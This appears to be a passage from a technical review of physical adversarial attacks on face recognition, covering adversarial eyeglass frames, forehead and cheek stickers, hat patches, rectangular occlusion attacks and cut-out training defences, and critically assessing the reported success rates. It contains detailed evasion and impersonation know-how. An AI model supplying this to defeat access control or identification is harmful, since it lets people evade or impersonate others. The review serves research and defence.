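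AGNs can also produce frames for people whose photographs were not used in training. When AGNs were trained on 100 people from the longer list, ten frames were enough for 92% of the others to dodge the VGG classifier and 94% to dodge the OpenFace one. The researchers used the test photographs to help select the ten frames, and each person could use whichever one worked, so a single frame for everyone would do worse.

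Attacks transferred better from VGG to OpenFace than from OpenFace to VGG. Digital eyeglass frames computed on VGG dodged OpenFace in 63% of attempts with ten people and 88% with 143, partly because OpenFace is weak against any glasses. Those computed on OpenFace dodged VGG in only 10% and 12% of attempts. When people wore the patterns, 44% to 52% of the video frames that fooled VGG also fooled OpenFace, while 20% to 28% of those that fooled OpenFace also fooled VGG.

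### How natural the frames looked

In the survey of how real the frames looked, each participant saw 15 real designs and 15 attack frames, all in the same shape. Participants judged 45% of the AGN frames intended for wearing to be real, compared with 34% of those from the 2016 method. Both figures were well below the one for real designs. Harder tasks made the patterns look less natural, and the share judged real fell to 43% for digital frames that also had to evade an attack detector and to 38% for frames meant to work on many people.

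Individual frames varied widely around these averages, and an attacker can choose the most convincing ones. Of the digital AGN frames, 26% passed as real at least 60% of the time, about as often as the more convincing half of the real designs. Of the frames meant to be worn, 14% reached that level.

Participants judged flat pictures of frames that nobody was wearing. The survey shows that AGN patterns resemble eyewear designs more closely than the 2016 patterns did, but a guard looking at a person in a paper-covered frame might notice other things, such as its material or fit. However, the participants knew that some frames were artificial, and a guard normally has no such warning.

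### From lists of people to feature vectors

All the classifiers in the trials where people wore the frames were closed-set systems that could identify at most 143 people, so the results may not carry over to open-set systems.

*On adversarial patches* (2019) describes a test of ArcFace, an open-set system, in which a man wore glasses with an unusually large frame. The researchers chose these glasses because frame size turned out to be crucial. Before the attack, the wearer's photographs had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.70 with his own stored vector and less than 0.30 with the target's.

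| Photographs | Similarity to the wearer | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 14 used to compute the pattern | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| 3 others, pattern added digitally | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 5 with the printed frame | 0.31 | 0.36 |

The pattern worked far better on the photographs it was fitted to than on new ones of the same person. Most of this drop in performance occurred before anything was printed, so 14 photographs were probably too few to represent the wearer's appearance.

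Whether the printed frame succeeded depends on the decision rule. A system that picks the most similar stored face would choose the target, but only by 0.06, which is less than twice the standard error with five photographs. *RobFR* lists a cosine threshold of about 0.28 for its ArcFace model. At that threshold, the wearer would pass as both the target and himself, achieving impersonation but not dodging. The threshold is only a rough guide because the two ArcFace models are not identical.

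### Thin frames and patches over the eyes

Many later results labelled "eyeglass" use a patch over the whole eye region instead of a thin frame. A thin frame covers about 6.5% of the image and leaves the eyes visible, whereas a 150 × 50 pixel rectangle on a 224 × 224 image covers 15%. The patch replaces the eyes, the lids and often the brows, so it removes identity information that a thin frame would have to outweigh. It also doesn't look like ordinary glasses.

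The shape of the region is not always clear from its label. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2021) calls its region an eyeglass frame. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022) lists that region as "Eyeglass" and has a separate entry for "Eyeglass frame", citing Sharif. The two papers share three authors, so the distinction is probably deliberate.

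In a simple control that supports the same conclusion, Xiao and colleagues cut the region out of the target's photograph and pasted it onto the attacker's face without any optimisation. ArcFace accepted the result as the target in 42% of cases, which would be surprising if the region covered only a thin strip of skin around the eyes.

Their main experiment used 400 pairs of photographs for each goal. They computed patches on ArcFace and tested them on two other open models and two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun. One method optimised each pixel separately. The other searched the outputs of an image generator trained on faces, so the patch always resembled parts of a face. The table gives the success rates on LFW photographs.

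| Goal and patch | ArcFace (known) | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, separate pixels | 100% | 25% | 52% | 16% | 59% |
| Dodging, face-like patch | 100% | 49% | 87% | 75% | 99% |
| Impersonation, region pasted from the target | 42% | 31% | 18% | 18% | 3% |
| Impersonation, separate pixels | 100% | 42% | 24% | 13% | 1% |
| Impersonation, face-like patch | 100% | 50% | 40% | 21% | 10% |

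An open-set system is thus no safer than a short list when the attacker knows the model completely. Against an unknown model, the result depends on the method and the target. On both commercial services, the optimised pixels impersonated the target less often than the pasted photograph did, because they were fitted to peculiarities of ArcFace that the other systems do not share. Patches from a generator trained on cars also succeeded in 98% of impersonation attempts against ArcFace, but only 6% to 8% of them transferred to CosFace and FaceNet. Face-like features transfer better, presumably because every recogniser must respond to them.

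These rates can't be assumed to hold for thin frames, which have less room for face-like features and leave the wearer's eyes visible. In the same paper's physical trial, which involved one volunteer and three targets, Xiao and colleagues reported cosine similarity to the target instead of success rates. With the face-like patches, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.33 on the two models not used to design the patches. Whether such values lead to acceptance depends on the operator's threshold.

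### Newer systems

Patterns designed for visible colours may look different in near-infrared images. Near-infrared cameras are common in access control, and some researchers had expected them to be more secure because their images vary less. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif (2023) tested that expectation with attacks designed for near-infrared recognition. The visible-light success rates above do not apply to these systems.

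No one appears to have tested thin frames in visible light on the recognisers of 2025 or 2026. For eyeglasses, the 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues describes only the 2016 frames and the AGNs. The closest recent test with wearers is in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), in which ten people wore a forehead patch in front of ArcFace and FaceNet. The most effective part of the patch was the strip just above the eyebrows, which the upper rim of a large frame might partly cover. However, the patch was much taller than a rim, so its success rates cannot be used as estimates for a frame.

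## Stickers and patches on the face or hat

An attacker trying to mislead a face recogniser with a sticker can choose the sticker's position, pattern and shape. Most researchers fix the position and use a program to compute the pattern. Some use ordinary stickers and search only for the best position, while others train a network to produce the pattern and shape together. These choices determine how much the attacker must know about the recogniser and how much printing can weaken the sticker's effect.

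### Computed patterns in a fixed position

The sticker attack in *FACESEC* places one rectangle on the forehead and one on each cheek. Tong and colleagues group stickers with eyeglass frames because an attacker could print either in fine detail on glossy photo paper. Their formula has no term for paper that bends around a cheek or is a few millimetres out of place, so it models only a flat, perfectly placed sticker.

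*AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) simulates how a printed colour rectangle bends when stuck to the front of a hat, which the wearer pulls down to the eyes. The simulated sheet follows a parabola, *z* = *a* · *x*², where *x* is the horizontal distance from its middle and *z* is the depth. Because paper bends but does not stretch, the length along the curve stays equal to the width of the flat sheet. The program then tilts the sheet to match the hat. At each step it slightly varies the curve, tilt and position, and changes the pattern to lower the image's cosine similarity to the wearer's stored photograph.

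Ten people aged 5 to 36 tested the stickers against a public ArcFace model. The program computed a separate sticker for each person from three photographs, and a fourth photograph showed the printed sticker. Komkov and Petiushko gave no success rate because ArcFace's threshold can range from 0.328 to 0.823. Only one of the ten final similarities was above 0.2, so at least nine wearers would have gone unrecognized even at the lowest of those thresholds. The similarity fell by more than 0.5 for everyone except two children under ten, whose similarity was lower to begin with.

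These results come from one photograph per person, taken in the same conditions as the photographs used to make the sticker. Four of the wearers also posed with tilted heads and in different light. The stickers still lowered the similarity, but the effect shrank as the head tipped back and less of the sticker was visible. They also lowered it on other recognition models, but by a smaller amount.

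The forehead patch in *On adversarial patches* was for impersonation. It measured 14 × 5 cm and used only shades of grey, because printing and photographing a patch each change its colours. In three photographs of the printed patch, ArcFace's average similarity was 0.39 to the target and 0.32 to the wearer, a narrow lead much like that of the large glasses in the same study. The published table may contain an error, because it gives a similarity to the target of only 0.22 on the four photographs used to compute the patch but 0.42 on three new ones. A patch normally works better on the photographs it was fitted to. The nose patch failed when printed, even after the researchers enlarged it.

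### Modelling the printer, the paper and the face

Komkov and Petiushko dropped the non-printability score because it made no difference in their experiments. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition*, Zheng, Fan and colleagues (2021) instead printed and photographed a colour palette and trained a small neural network to predict how each digital colour would look in the photograph. Their method, PadvFace, passes the pattern through this network before any other simulation step, so the optimisation works with the predicted colours.

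PadvFace then bends the sticker along a parabola, rotates it and shifts it to imitate careless placement. It pastes the result onto the forehead in one of four photographs, which show the wearer happy, sad, neutral or with an open mouth. Finally, it randomly changes the angle, size, contrast and brightness of the whole picture.

Expectation over transformation would give all these conditions equal weight. Zheng and colleagues start with the easy ones. For dodging, the loss *L* in each condition is (1 + cos)/2, so a high loss means that the sticker is still failing there. The program gives the condition the weight

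*p* = 1 − *L*/*λ*

or zero if *L* exceeds *λ*, and raises *λ* in stages. Suppose the loss is 0.4 in even light and 0.7 in shadow. With *λ* = 0.8 the weights are 0.5 and 0.125, so even light dominates. With *λ* = 1.4 they are about 0.71 and 0.5, and the shadow counts for much more.

Ten people wore the 13 × 5.8 cm stickers in front of a camera that moved on a rail by up to five degrees sideways and two degrees up or down. The target was again a public ArcFace model. To compare PadvFace with AdvHat, Zheng and colleagues left out the changes in expression and lighting, which AdvHat does not model, and averaged the cosine similarities over the ten wearers.

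| Goal | No sticker | AdvHat | PadvFace, reduced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging (similarity to the wearer, lower is better) | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Impersonation (similarity to the target, higher is better) | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The differences are small, but they change how many attacks would succeed at *RobFR*'s ArcFace threshold of about 0.28. Judged by average similarity, dodging would succeed for four or five of the ten wearers with PadvFace and for at most one with AdvHat. Impersonation would succeed for six with PadvFace and two or three with AdvHat.

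AdvHat did much worse in Zheng and colleagues' tests than in its own paper, although the target was apparently the same model. Komkov and Petiushko reported similarity below 0.2 for nine of their ten wearers, but the lowest that Zheng and colleagues measured for AdvHat was 0.28. Zheng and colleagues averaged about 35 video frames per wearer from a moving camera, which may explain part of the gap. Different printers and sticker placement may also have contributed. A single photograph taken under matching conditions probably overstates how well a sticker works.

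Zheng and colleagues tested the colour network on three wearers. With it, their similarities to themselves fell from 0.29 to 0.22, from 0.38 to 0.32 and from 0.19 to 0.16. On three other wearers, the full method produced a lower average similarity than the reduced version in every lighting condition and with every expression. The difference was largest, at 0.12, when the wearers opened their mouths. It was still about 0.07 with a neutral face in normal light, the situation for which the reduced version had been designed, so some of the benefit comes from a generally sturdier pattern and not from preparation for particular conditions.

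### Ordinary stickers in a searched position

*Meaningful Adversarial Stickers for Face Recognition in Physical World* (Guo, Wei and colleagues, 2021) uses shop-bought stickers, so the attack does not depend on accurately printing a computed pattern. The attack searches only for the sticker's position and rotation angle. The attacker needs no gradients, only the probabilities that the recogniser returns for each trial image. A region mask keeps the sticker off the eyes and mouth, partly so that liveness checks based on blinking still work.

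When Guo and colleagues tried every permitted position on some faces, they found that the successful ones lay close together. Their search exploits this. It starts with 120 random combinations of position and angle and improves them for up to 30 rounds, producing new candidates in two ways:

- It takes the best combination so far and adds half the difference between two others. If the best angle is 10 degrees and the other two are 50 and 30, the new angle is 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 degrees.
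- It moves the sticker one step in each of eight directions from the better positions and keeps the best of the eight.

A candidate survives if it scores better than the combination it would replace. For dodging, the score is at first the probability of the right person, and lower is better. Once the runner-up is nearly as probable as the right person, the program also tries to raise the runner-up's probability. With the same sticker and number of rounds, a standard evolutionary search dodged recognition by FaceNet in 29% of LFW photographs, and the full search did so in 76%. A low success rate may therefore be due more to a poor search than to a harmless sticker.

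The digital test used 1,000 photographs from LFW and 1,000 from CelebA, a collection of celebrity pictures. The recognisers had identified all 2,000 correctly. The targets were closed-set systems with 5,749 and 8,192 enrolled people. The table gives the range over three stickers.

| Goal and photographs | FaceNet | SphereFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, LFW | 63–76% | 43–64% | 54–70% |
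| Dodging, CelebA | 74–82% | 57–73% | 69–79% |
| Impersonation, LFW | 46–51% | 30–31% | 46–48% |
| Impersonation, CelebA | 48–49% | 37–42% | 43–48% |

Successful attacks needed 442 to 870 queries on average. Failed attempts, which use up the whole budget, do not enter that average.

The dodging rates are plausible, but the classifiers were probably weak. More than 4,000 people in LFW have only one photograph there, so a classifier has very little to learn their faces from. The impersonation rates are harder to believe. Guo and colleagues say they chose the targets at random. If they drew them evenly from the whole list, a 50% success rate means that moving one sticker around can make a typical face pass for more than 2,800 people. The search tries only a few thousand positions and angles, and neighbouring positions tend to produce the same prediction. Either the targets were easier than randomly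 drawn ones would be, or Guo and colleagues counted successes generously.

For the physical test, people wore stickers at the computed positions and turned their heads in front of a video camera. Guo and colleagues report results for three subjects per model and count the frames in which the recogniser matched the wearer to the wrong person.

| Simulation of the sticker | FaceNet | SphereFace | CosFace |
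|---|---|---|---|
| Bent and tilted to fit a 3D model of the face | 93–98% | 83–91% | 83–87% |
| Flat | 48–60% | 33–55% | 45–48% |

The rates in the upper row are higher than the digital ones because they show how long a sticker keeps working on a few selected people, whereas the digital rates show how often the search finds a working position at all. The lower row shows that how well the position works depends on the quality of the simulation used to find it, even though nothing had to be printed.

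Guo and colleagues also report that their stickers dodged the three models in 64% to 76% of LFW photographs, compared with 10% to 29% for AdvHat and 10% to 21% for adversarial glasses. The comparison is unequal because their search queried the target model hundreds of times for each photograph, while the hat and eyeglass patterns were made on a different model and had to transfer to the target. It shows the value of access to the target's outputs but is weak evidence about which object carries a perturbation best.

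Wei and colleagues describe a method, PPAttack, that searches for a patch's pattern and position together. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward.

### Stickers with a generated outline

Square stickers fit badly on a face because their corners can cover the eyes. FaceAdv, the method in *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*, therefore trains a generator with three branches, each producing a pattern and an outline for one sticker. A discriminator compares the outlines with 15,000 images of circles, squares, pentagons, hexagons and heptagons. The generator has to produce outlines that the discriminator accepts, fool the recogniser and keep the colours smooth. If an outline cuts away part of the pattern that the attack needs, the attack weakens, and the next training step corrects the outline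 or the pattern.

The discriminator evaluates only the outlines, so the patterns need not resemble real stickers. FaceAdv reports that all attempts to train the generator on cartoon characters and national flags failed. The ordinary stickers used by Guo and colleagues look more natural, but only their position and angle can be varied.

FaceAdv assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the recogniser. Its developers tested it on closed-set systems for 153 people, built on ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet, with ten student volunteers as attackers. For comparison, they reimplemented the AGN eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues.

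| Attack | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, digital, stickers | 84.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Dodging, digital, frames | 86.5% | 99.5% | 93.0% |
| Dodging, worn, stickers | 75.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Dodging, worn, frames | 50.0% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Impersonation, digital, stickers | 63.2% | 88.7% | 94.5% |
| Impersonation, digital, frames | 14.8% | 70.8% | 25.7% |
| Impersonation, worn, stickers | 4.2% | 29.2% | 54.2% |
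| Impersonation, worn, frames | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On digital images, stickers and frames are about equally good for dodging, but stickers are better for impersonation. Stickers also work better when people wear them. The team says the frames fail because they are too small and because recognisers trained on millions of photographs resist them. Size is not an obvious reason, since three FaceAdv stickers cover at most 6.75% of the flat template on which the program designs them, about the same percentage as a thin frame covers of an aligned photograph. These percentages are only roughly comparable because they refer to different images.

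The worn results come from fewer trials than the paper suggests. It describes ten attackers with about 110 video frames each and defines the success rate as a share of those frames. But the worn dodging rates in the table are all multiples of 1/8 and the impersonation rates are all multiples of 1/24, which would happen if there were eight wearers and three targets and each attempt counted as one success or failure. The 54.2% impersonation rate on FaceNet would then be 13 successes in 24 attempts, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, and the lead over eyeglass frames on ArcFace would be a single success.

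Even a small increase in sticker size can make impersonation more successful. In digital tests with 450 images per size, the team enlarged each sticker from 80 to 100 pixels a side on a template 600 pixels wide. The success rate rose from 17% to 57% on ArcFace, from 58% to 89% on CosFace and from 90% to nearly 100% on FaceNet. On a real face, the sticker on the nose cannot be made much larger without covering the eyes.

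### Which parts of the face matter

Komkov and Petiushko moved the hat sticker up and down in digital tests and found that lower positions worked better. When they let the program adjust the position as well as the pattern, it always moved the sticker down towards the eyes. The patterns often looked like raised eyebrows, which may be the most useful facial feature to draw on a forehead. *On adversarial patches* also reports that sketches of facial features appeared on its patches. These findings agree with the 2025 forehead tests, in which the strip just above the eyebrows accounted for most of the effect. All three studies optimised against ArcFace, though, so they are not independent evidence about recognisers in general.

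FaceAdv allows a comparison between models. The team chose five candidate places with a method that highlights the parts of an image on which a network's decision depends: the two brow ridges, the bridge of the nose and the two folds that run from the nose to the corners of the mouth. They then tried all ten ways of placing three stickers of equal size, with five attackers and two targets. The best combination differed between the models:

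| Model | Best places for three stickers |
|---|---|
| ArcFace | Left brow ridge, bridge of the nose, left fold |
| CosFace | Both brow ridges, left fold |
| FaceNet | Both brow ridges, bridge of the nose |

Every winning combination includes a brow ridge, but this is weak evidence because nine of the ten combinations the team tried include one. The preference for the left side may be chance, because there were only ten pairs of attacker and target. The differences between models are more informative. A position chosen for one recogniser may work poorly against another, so a fixed layout can make one model look more robust just because the stickers miss the areas it relies on.

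None of these tests compares cheek and forehead patches of the same size, so they do not show which of *FACESEC*'s three rectangles contributes most to its results. It is doubtful that a nose patch works on its own. A single nose patch failed when printed, and FaceAdv always used its nose stickers with two other stickers.

### Patches from 2025 and 2026

Recent work makes patches look less artificial by using diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *SAP-DIFF* (2025) searches the model's internal representation instead of individual pixels. It suppresses the features that the generator would normally draw, steers the patch towards the target person's feature vector and fits it to the surface of the face. The attacker needs only the recogniser's output for each query.

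Sayyafzadeh, Chi and Bernadin (2026), in *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches*, compute a noise pattern with one gradient step, refine it with a diffusion model and blur it so that it blends into the face. They report an overall success rate of 81.11%, but it is unclear what this measures, because they name several target networks, including a general image classifier, and do not say which of them produced the figure or how many images it covers. The classifier's confidence rose on average under attack, although they present a fall in confidence as a sign of success. They compare the method with three earlier works, but these deal with scene classification, the design of image classifiers and the discovery of adversarial examples, not with patches on faces. The result therefore does not justify ranking diffusion-made patches above the older stickers.

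The forehead patch in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) has better evidence behind it. Borsukiewicz and colleagues criticize physical attacks because they often have to be computed for each person, and this method, called GaP, is meant to produce one patch for everyone. It starts with a blank rectangle and adds 32 random grey blobs one at a time, at each step keeping the blob that most reduces ArcFace's similarity score. A full run takes roughly 10,000 to 20,000 queries. The published algorithm scores each blob on two photographs of a single person, and the paper does not explain how this produces a pattern that works for everyone.

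The table shows how often the patch pushed the similarity of two LFW photographs of the same person below the threshold. The program queried only ArcFace, so the other two columns show how well the patch transfers to other models.

| Patch | ArcFace | FaceNet | SphereFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Forehead cut from another person's photograph | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
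| GaP | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

On ArcFace, nearly all the effect comes from the computed pattern. On FaceNet, an image of someone else's forehead is enough in two out of three cases, and the computed pattern adds only 18 percentage points. High transfer rates to FaceNet may therefore be due more to FaceNet than to the patch.

The same paper lists the ordinary stickers of Guo and colleagues as a weaker attack, but the 72.93% it gives for SphereFace on LFW is their CelebA result. Their best LFW figure for that model is 64.08%. The success criteria also differ, since Guo and colleagues needed a classifier to identify the face as the wrong person, while GaP only had to make a match fail.

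GaP's success also depends on how the search works. On ArcFace, its success rate fell from 80.7% to 70.1% when the program could use colour and to 65.4% when the pattern no longer had to be symmetrical. The larger search space still contained the good grey, symmetrical patterns, but the search failed to find them. Simpler patterns can therefore be more effective when an attacker has a limited number of queries.

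Ten people then wore the printed patch and walked towards a camera, indoors and outdoors, while moving their heads by up to 15 degrees. The recogniser compared each video frame with a database that included ten reference photographs of every participant. ArcFace picked the wrong person in 63% to 72% of frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. Both made more errors with CelebA as the database than with LFW. The published results include no videos of participants wearing a plain patch or a picture of another person's forehead, so it is impossible to tell how much of the effect on FaceNet is due to the computed pattern.

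## Rectangles and other occlusions

A person could wear many objects besides eyeglass frames and stickers in front of a camera, and nobody can test a recogniser against all of them. Wu and colleagues therefore looked for one simple attack that could represent the rest. They observed that most such objects cover part of the picture with an adversarial pattern. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion must keep the object small, but can often choose its shape and position.

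The rectangular occlusion attack (ROA) fixes the size of a rectangle and lets the attacker choose its position and content. On a 224 × 224 photograph, the rectangle measures 100 × 50 or 70 × 70 pixels, either of which covers about 10% of the image. The goal is always dodging, because a defender cannot know whom an attacker might want to impersonate.

In some ways ROA is stronger than a real object. It can place the rectangle somewhere different in each photograph, including where nobody could wear anything, such as the background beside the head. The rectangle can also contain any pattern that fits inside it, so a recogniser that withstands every such rectangle will also withstand a smaller sticker. But it cannot reproduce an object that extends beyond its edges, such as a set of three stickers on the forehead and both cheeks. Good results against ROA therefore suggest, but do not guarantee,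 robustness to other shapes.

Wu and colleagues designed the attack mainly to produce training images for a defence, but others have since used it as a test. For example, *Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (Shao, Perera and colleagues, 2022) applied it to classifiers of objects instead of faces.

### Finding the position and filling the rectangle

The most thorough search would run PGD at every position and keep the result with the highest loss. A 100 × 50 rectangle can occupy 125 × 175 = 21,875 positions in a 224 × 224 image. Running 50 PGD steps at each position would require more than a million gradient calculations per photograph.

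Wu and colleagues avoid this by choosing the position first and the pattern afterwards:

1. The program slides a plain mid-grey rectangle over the photograph in jumps of five pixels and records the loss at each stop.
2. It fixes the rectangle where the loss was highest.
3. It runs PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle and leaves all others unchanged.

With jumps of five pixels, there are 25 × 35 = 875 positions at which the whole rectangle fits. To test each position, the program runs the photograph through the network once (a forward pass) and calculates no gradient. The third stage uses 7 to 50 PGD steps, with larger steps when there are fewer. Either seven steps of 32 brightness levels or 50 steps of 4 can take a pixel from mid-grey to black or white.

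Choosing the rectangle's position before optimizing its pattern saves time but can miss the best attack. Suppose the grey rectangle produces a loss of 1.4 over the eyes, 0.9 over the mouth and 0.2 over the hair. The program selects the eyes, where PGD might raise the loss to 6. A pattern over the mouth might have raised it to 7, but the program never tests one there.

Even 875 forward passes are slow when a defender has to repeat the attack for thousands of training photographs. The faster version starts by calculating the gradient of the loss once, for the unaltered photograph. It then gives each position a sensitivity score:

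sensitivity = Σ (∇*L*ᵢ)², over all pixels *i* in the rectangle

The search then tries the grey rectangle only at the *C* positions with the highest scores. For faces, Wu and colleagues set *C* to 30, so the search needs 30 forward passes and one gradient calculation instead of 875 forward passes.

The shortcut can fail because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and a grey rectangle is a large change. In the example above, the sensitivity might be 8 over the mouth, 5 over the eyes and 1 over the hair. With *C* = 1, the program would test only the mouth. With *C* = 2, it would test the mouth and the eyes, and correctly choose the eyes. The faster version tests a subset of the positions in the full search, so it can never find a better one for the grey rectangle. It could still produce a stronger attack by luck, because the best position for grey is not always the best one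 for a pattern.

The published evidence on how much quality the faster search loses is indirect. Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on rectangles from each version of the search and compared how well those classifiers resisted other attacks. The ones trained with the faster search did slightly worse against eyeglass frames. All the classifiers kept more than 96% accuracy against square patches covering up to 10% of the image, but the results at 20% are inconsistent. With 100 × 50 training rectangles, accuracy was 81% for the full search and 57% for the faster one, but with 70 × 70 rectangles it was 63% for the full search and 92% for the faster one. This reversal suggests that chance in training matters at least as much as the search method. Comparing the final loss of both versions on the same photographs would be a more direct test.

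ROA's first stage searches for the position where a blank rectangle harms recognition most. Wu and colleagues print examples in which the rectangles fall on the eyes and the upper lip, and they remark that these faces are harder to recognise even for a human. Some of ROA's effect must therefore come from hiding features, regardless of the pattern inside the rectangle.

### Irregular shapes

A rectangle has four straight sides and no holes, and four numbers are enough to describe it. By contrast, a spectacle frame surrounds two openings, stickers can be several separate pieces, and a face mask has a curved edge. A defence developed only on rectangles may depend on features that these objects lack.

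Liu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *RADAP*, tested for this problem with randomly generated irregular shapes. They took the method from *FMix* (Harris, Marcu and colleagues, 2020), which aimed to improve image classifiers by training them on pictures that combine parts of two photographs. The established technique pasted a rectangular piece of one photograph into the other. Harris and colleagues objected that this limits the number of possible combinations and puts the same kind of straight edge into every training image.

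Their method relies on the fact that any image can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture and form broad light and dark areas, while high-frequency waves form fine detail. The program draws a random complex number *z*ᵢ,ⱼ for each wave, which sets its strength and offset. The real and imaginary parts are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The program then weakens each wave according to its frequency *f*ᵢ,ⱼ:

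*z*ᵢ,ⱼ / *f*ᵢ,ⱼ^*δ*

Harris and colleagues usually set *δ* to 3, so a wave with twice the frequency has an eighth of the strength, and one with ten times the frequency has a thousandth. This is a low-pass filter, which leaves mostly the low frequencies. Adding up the waves (an inverse Fourier transform) and keeping the real part gives a blurry grey image that looks rather like clouds.

The program thresholds the clouds to make a region mask, setting the brightest share *λ* of the pixels to 1 and the rest to 0. For a 112 × 112 image with *λ* = 0.1, the 1,254 brightest of the 12,544 pixels become the shape. It may be one blob with a ragged edge or several separate pieces, and it may have holes. A smaller *δ* would leave more high-frequency detail and break the shape into specks.

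These Fourier shapes test whether a result depends on the patch's outline, and are not meant to resemble anything a person would wear. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the outline sometimes mattered. One existing defence, which locates a patch and covers it, kept 89% accuracy against random rectangles but only 31% against glasses and 22% against Fourier shapes. Testing it on rectangles alone would have greatly overstated its effectiveness.

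The program places the rectangles in that comparison at random, unlike ROA, which searches for the most damaging position. Some probably fall on parts of the image that matter little, which may be why the undefended recogniser still identified 14% of photographs under attack with random rectangles, compared with 6% for Fourier shapes and practically none for glasses, stickers and face masks.

### Hiding the face and misleading the recogniser

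An attack with a worn object can cause errors in two ways. The object hides part of the face, which would reduce accuracy even if the object were blank, and its pattern pushes the network towards a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues' measurements make it possible to separate these effects, although they collected them to evaluate parts of their defence.

Liu and colleagues tested MobileFaceNet, a network small enough for phones, trained as a closed-set system for 100 people. They attacked it using PGD for dodging, with 100 steps and full knowledge of the network. Without an attack, the undefended system identified 89.43% of the photographs. They then measured its accuracy under attack, and again after covering exactly the pixels the attack was allowed to change. Covering those pixels removes the pattern but also hides that part of the face.

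The loss from hiding is the drop from 89.43% to the covered score. For glasses, this is 89.43 − 64.23 = 25.20 percentage points. The loss from the pattern is the further drop from the covered score to the score under attack. For glasses, this is 64.23 − 0 = 64.23 points.

| Shape | Accuracy when covered | Accuracy under attack | Loss from hiding | Further loss from the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
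| Glasses | 64.23% | 0.00% | 25.20 points | 64.23 points |
| Stickers | 82.96% | 0.04% | 6.47 points | 82.92 points |
| Face mask | 61.95% | 0.00% | 27.48 points | 61.95 points |
| Random rectangles | 79.27% | 14.12% | 10.16 points | 65.15 points |
| Fourier shapes | 55.32% | 5.51% | 34.11 points | 49.81 points |

For every shape, the pattern accounts for more of the loss than hiding part of the face does. Hiding still makes up 28% of the total loss for glasses and 31% for the face mask, compared with 7% for stickers. Covering the glasses region hurts recognition almost as much as covering the nose and mouth, presumably because the area around the eyes is so useful for telling people apart.

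The last column cannot be used to rank the patterns. Stickers have the highest figure only because the recogniser still identified 83% of photographs with the sticker region covered, so its accuracy had further to fall. Once accuracy reaches zero, a stronger pattern cannot lower it. To compare the patterns, Liu and colleagues would have had to weaken all the attacks until the recogniser could still identify some photographs under each one.

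The subtraction also overstates how much the attack hid, because covering the region hid it completely. The attack could change each colour value by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 brightness steps, so traces of the eyes or mouth remained visible under the pattern. The table is therefore a better guide to an opaque object of the same shape than to the digital attack that Liu and colleagues ran.

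Sampling error is a smaller concern here than in most of the tests with worn objects. The lowest non-zero accuracy in the paper is 0.02%, which implies at least 4,000 test photographs if each was tested once. With that many photographs, the usual 95% margin of error is at most about 1.5 percentage points. This margin does not include variation between training runs, and another network might depend more on the eyes or less on the mouth.

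### Training on photographs with pieces missing

Training on partly hidden faces can prevent much of the accuracy loss that occlusion causes. Cutout blanks out a random rectangle in each training photograph and leaves the person's name unchanged. If the rectangle hides the eyes, the network has to use the nose, mouth or outline of the face, so after many such photographs it depends less on any one feature. Liu and colleagues replaced the rectangles with Fourier shapes and called the result FCutout. They drew the share *λ* at random between 0 and 1, so the shapes hid almost nothing in some photographs and almost everything in others.

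The table gives the accuracy after covering each shape, for three versions of the recogniser that differ only in this part of their training.

| Covered region | Ordinary training | Rectangular cut-outs | Fourier cut-outs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.43% | 92.97% | 94.09% |
| Glasses | 64.23% | 88.70% | 91.42% |
| Stickers | 82.96% | 90.83% | 92.56% |
| Face mask | 61.95% | 83.08% | 87.46% |
| Random rectangles | 79.27% | 90.82% | 92.12% |
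| Fourier shapes | 55.32% | 71.93% | 78.90% |

With Fourier cut-outs, glasses reduce accuracy by 2.67 points instead of 25.20, stickers by 1.53 instead of 6.47, and the face mask by 6.63 instead of 27.48. Accuracy on uncovered photographs also rises, probably because training images that keep changing are harder to memorise.

Most of the improvement comes from training with cut-outs at all. Rectangular cut-outs alone raise the score for glasses by 24 points, and irregular outlines add fewer than 3 more. Irregular outlines help most on the Fourier shapes, adding 7 points, but those test shapes come from the same generator as the training shapes. The 4 points they add for the face mask are better evidence that varied shapes help, since neither kind of training used that outline.

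Training with cut-outs does not protect the recogniser from adversarial patterns. When Liu and colleagues attacked the version trained with Fourier cut-outs and left the patches uncovered, it identified no photographs with glasses or face masks and 0.32% of those with stickers. Random cut-outs only remove information, so they don't expose the network to the misleading information in an adversarial pattern. To resist such patterns, the network has to be trained on attacks such as ROA.

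Defences that find a patch and cover it still need cut-out training. The ordinary recogniser is 64% accurate when glasses are covered exactly, so even a perfect detector could not raise its accuracy much above that.

### The plain-occlusion control

These results are a strong argument for including a blank object of the same size and position in every dodging test. The ordinary recogniser fails on 38% of photographs when the face mask's region is merely covered, and on 17% when the stickers' region is. If a researcher printed a useless pattern on opaque versions of both, the face mask would appear to be the better attack by about 21 percentage points, solely because of the area it hides.

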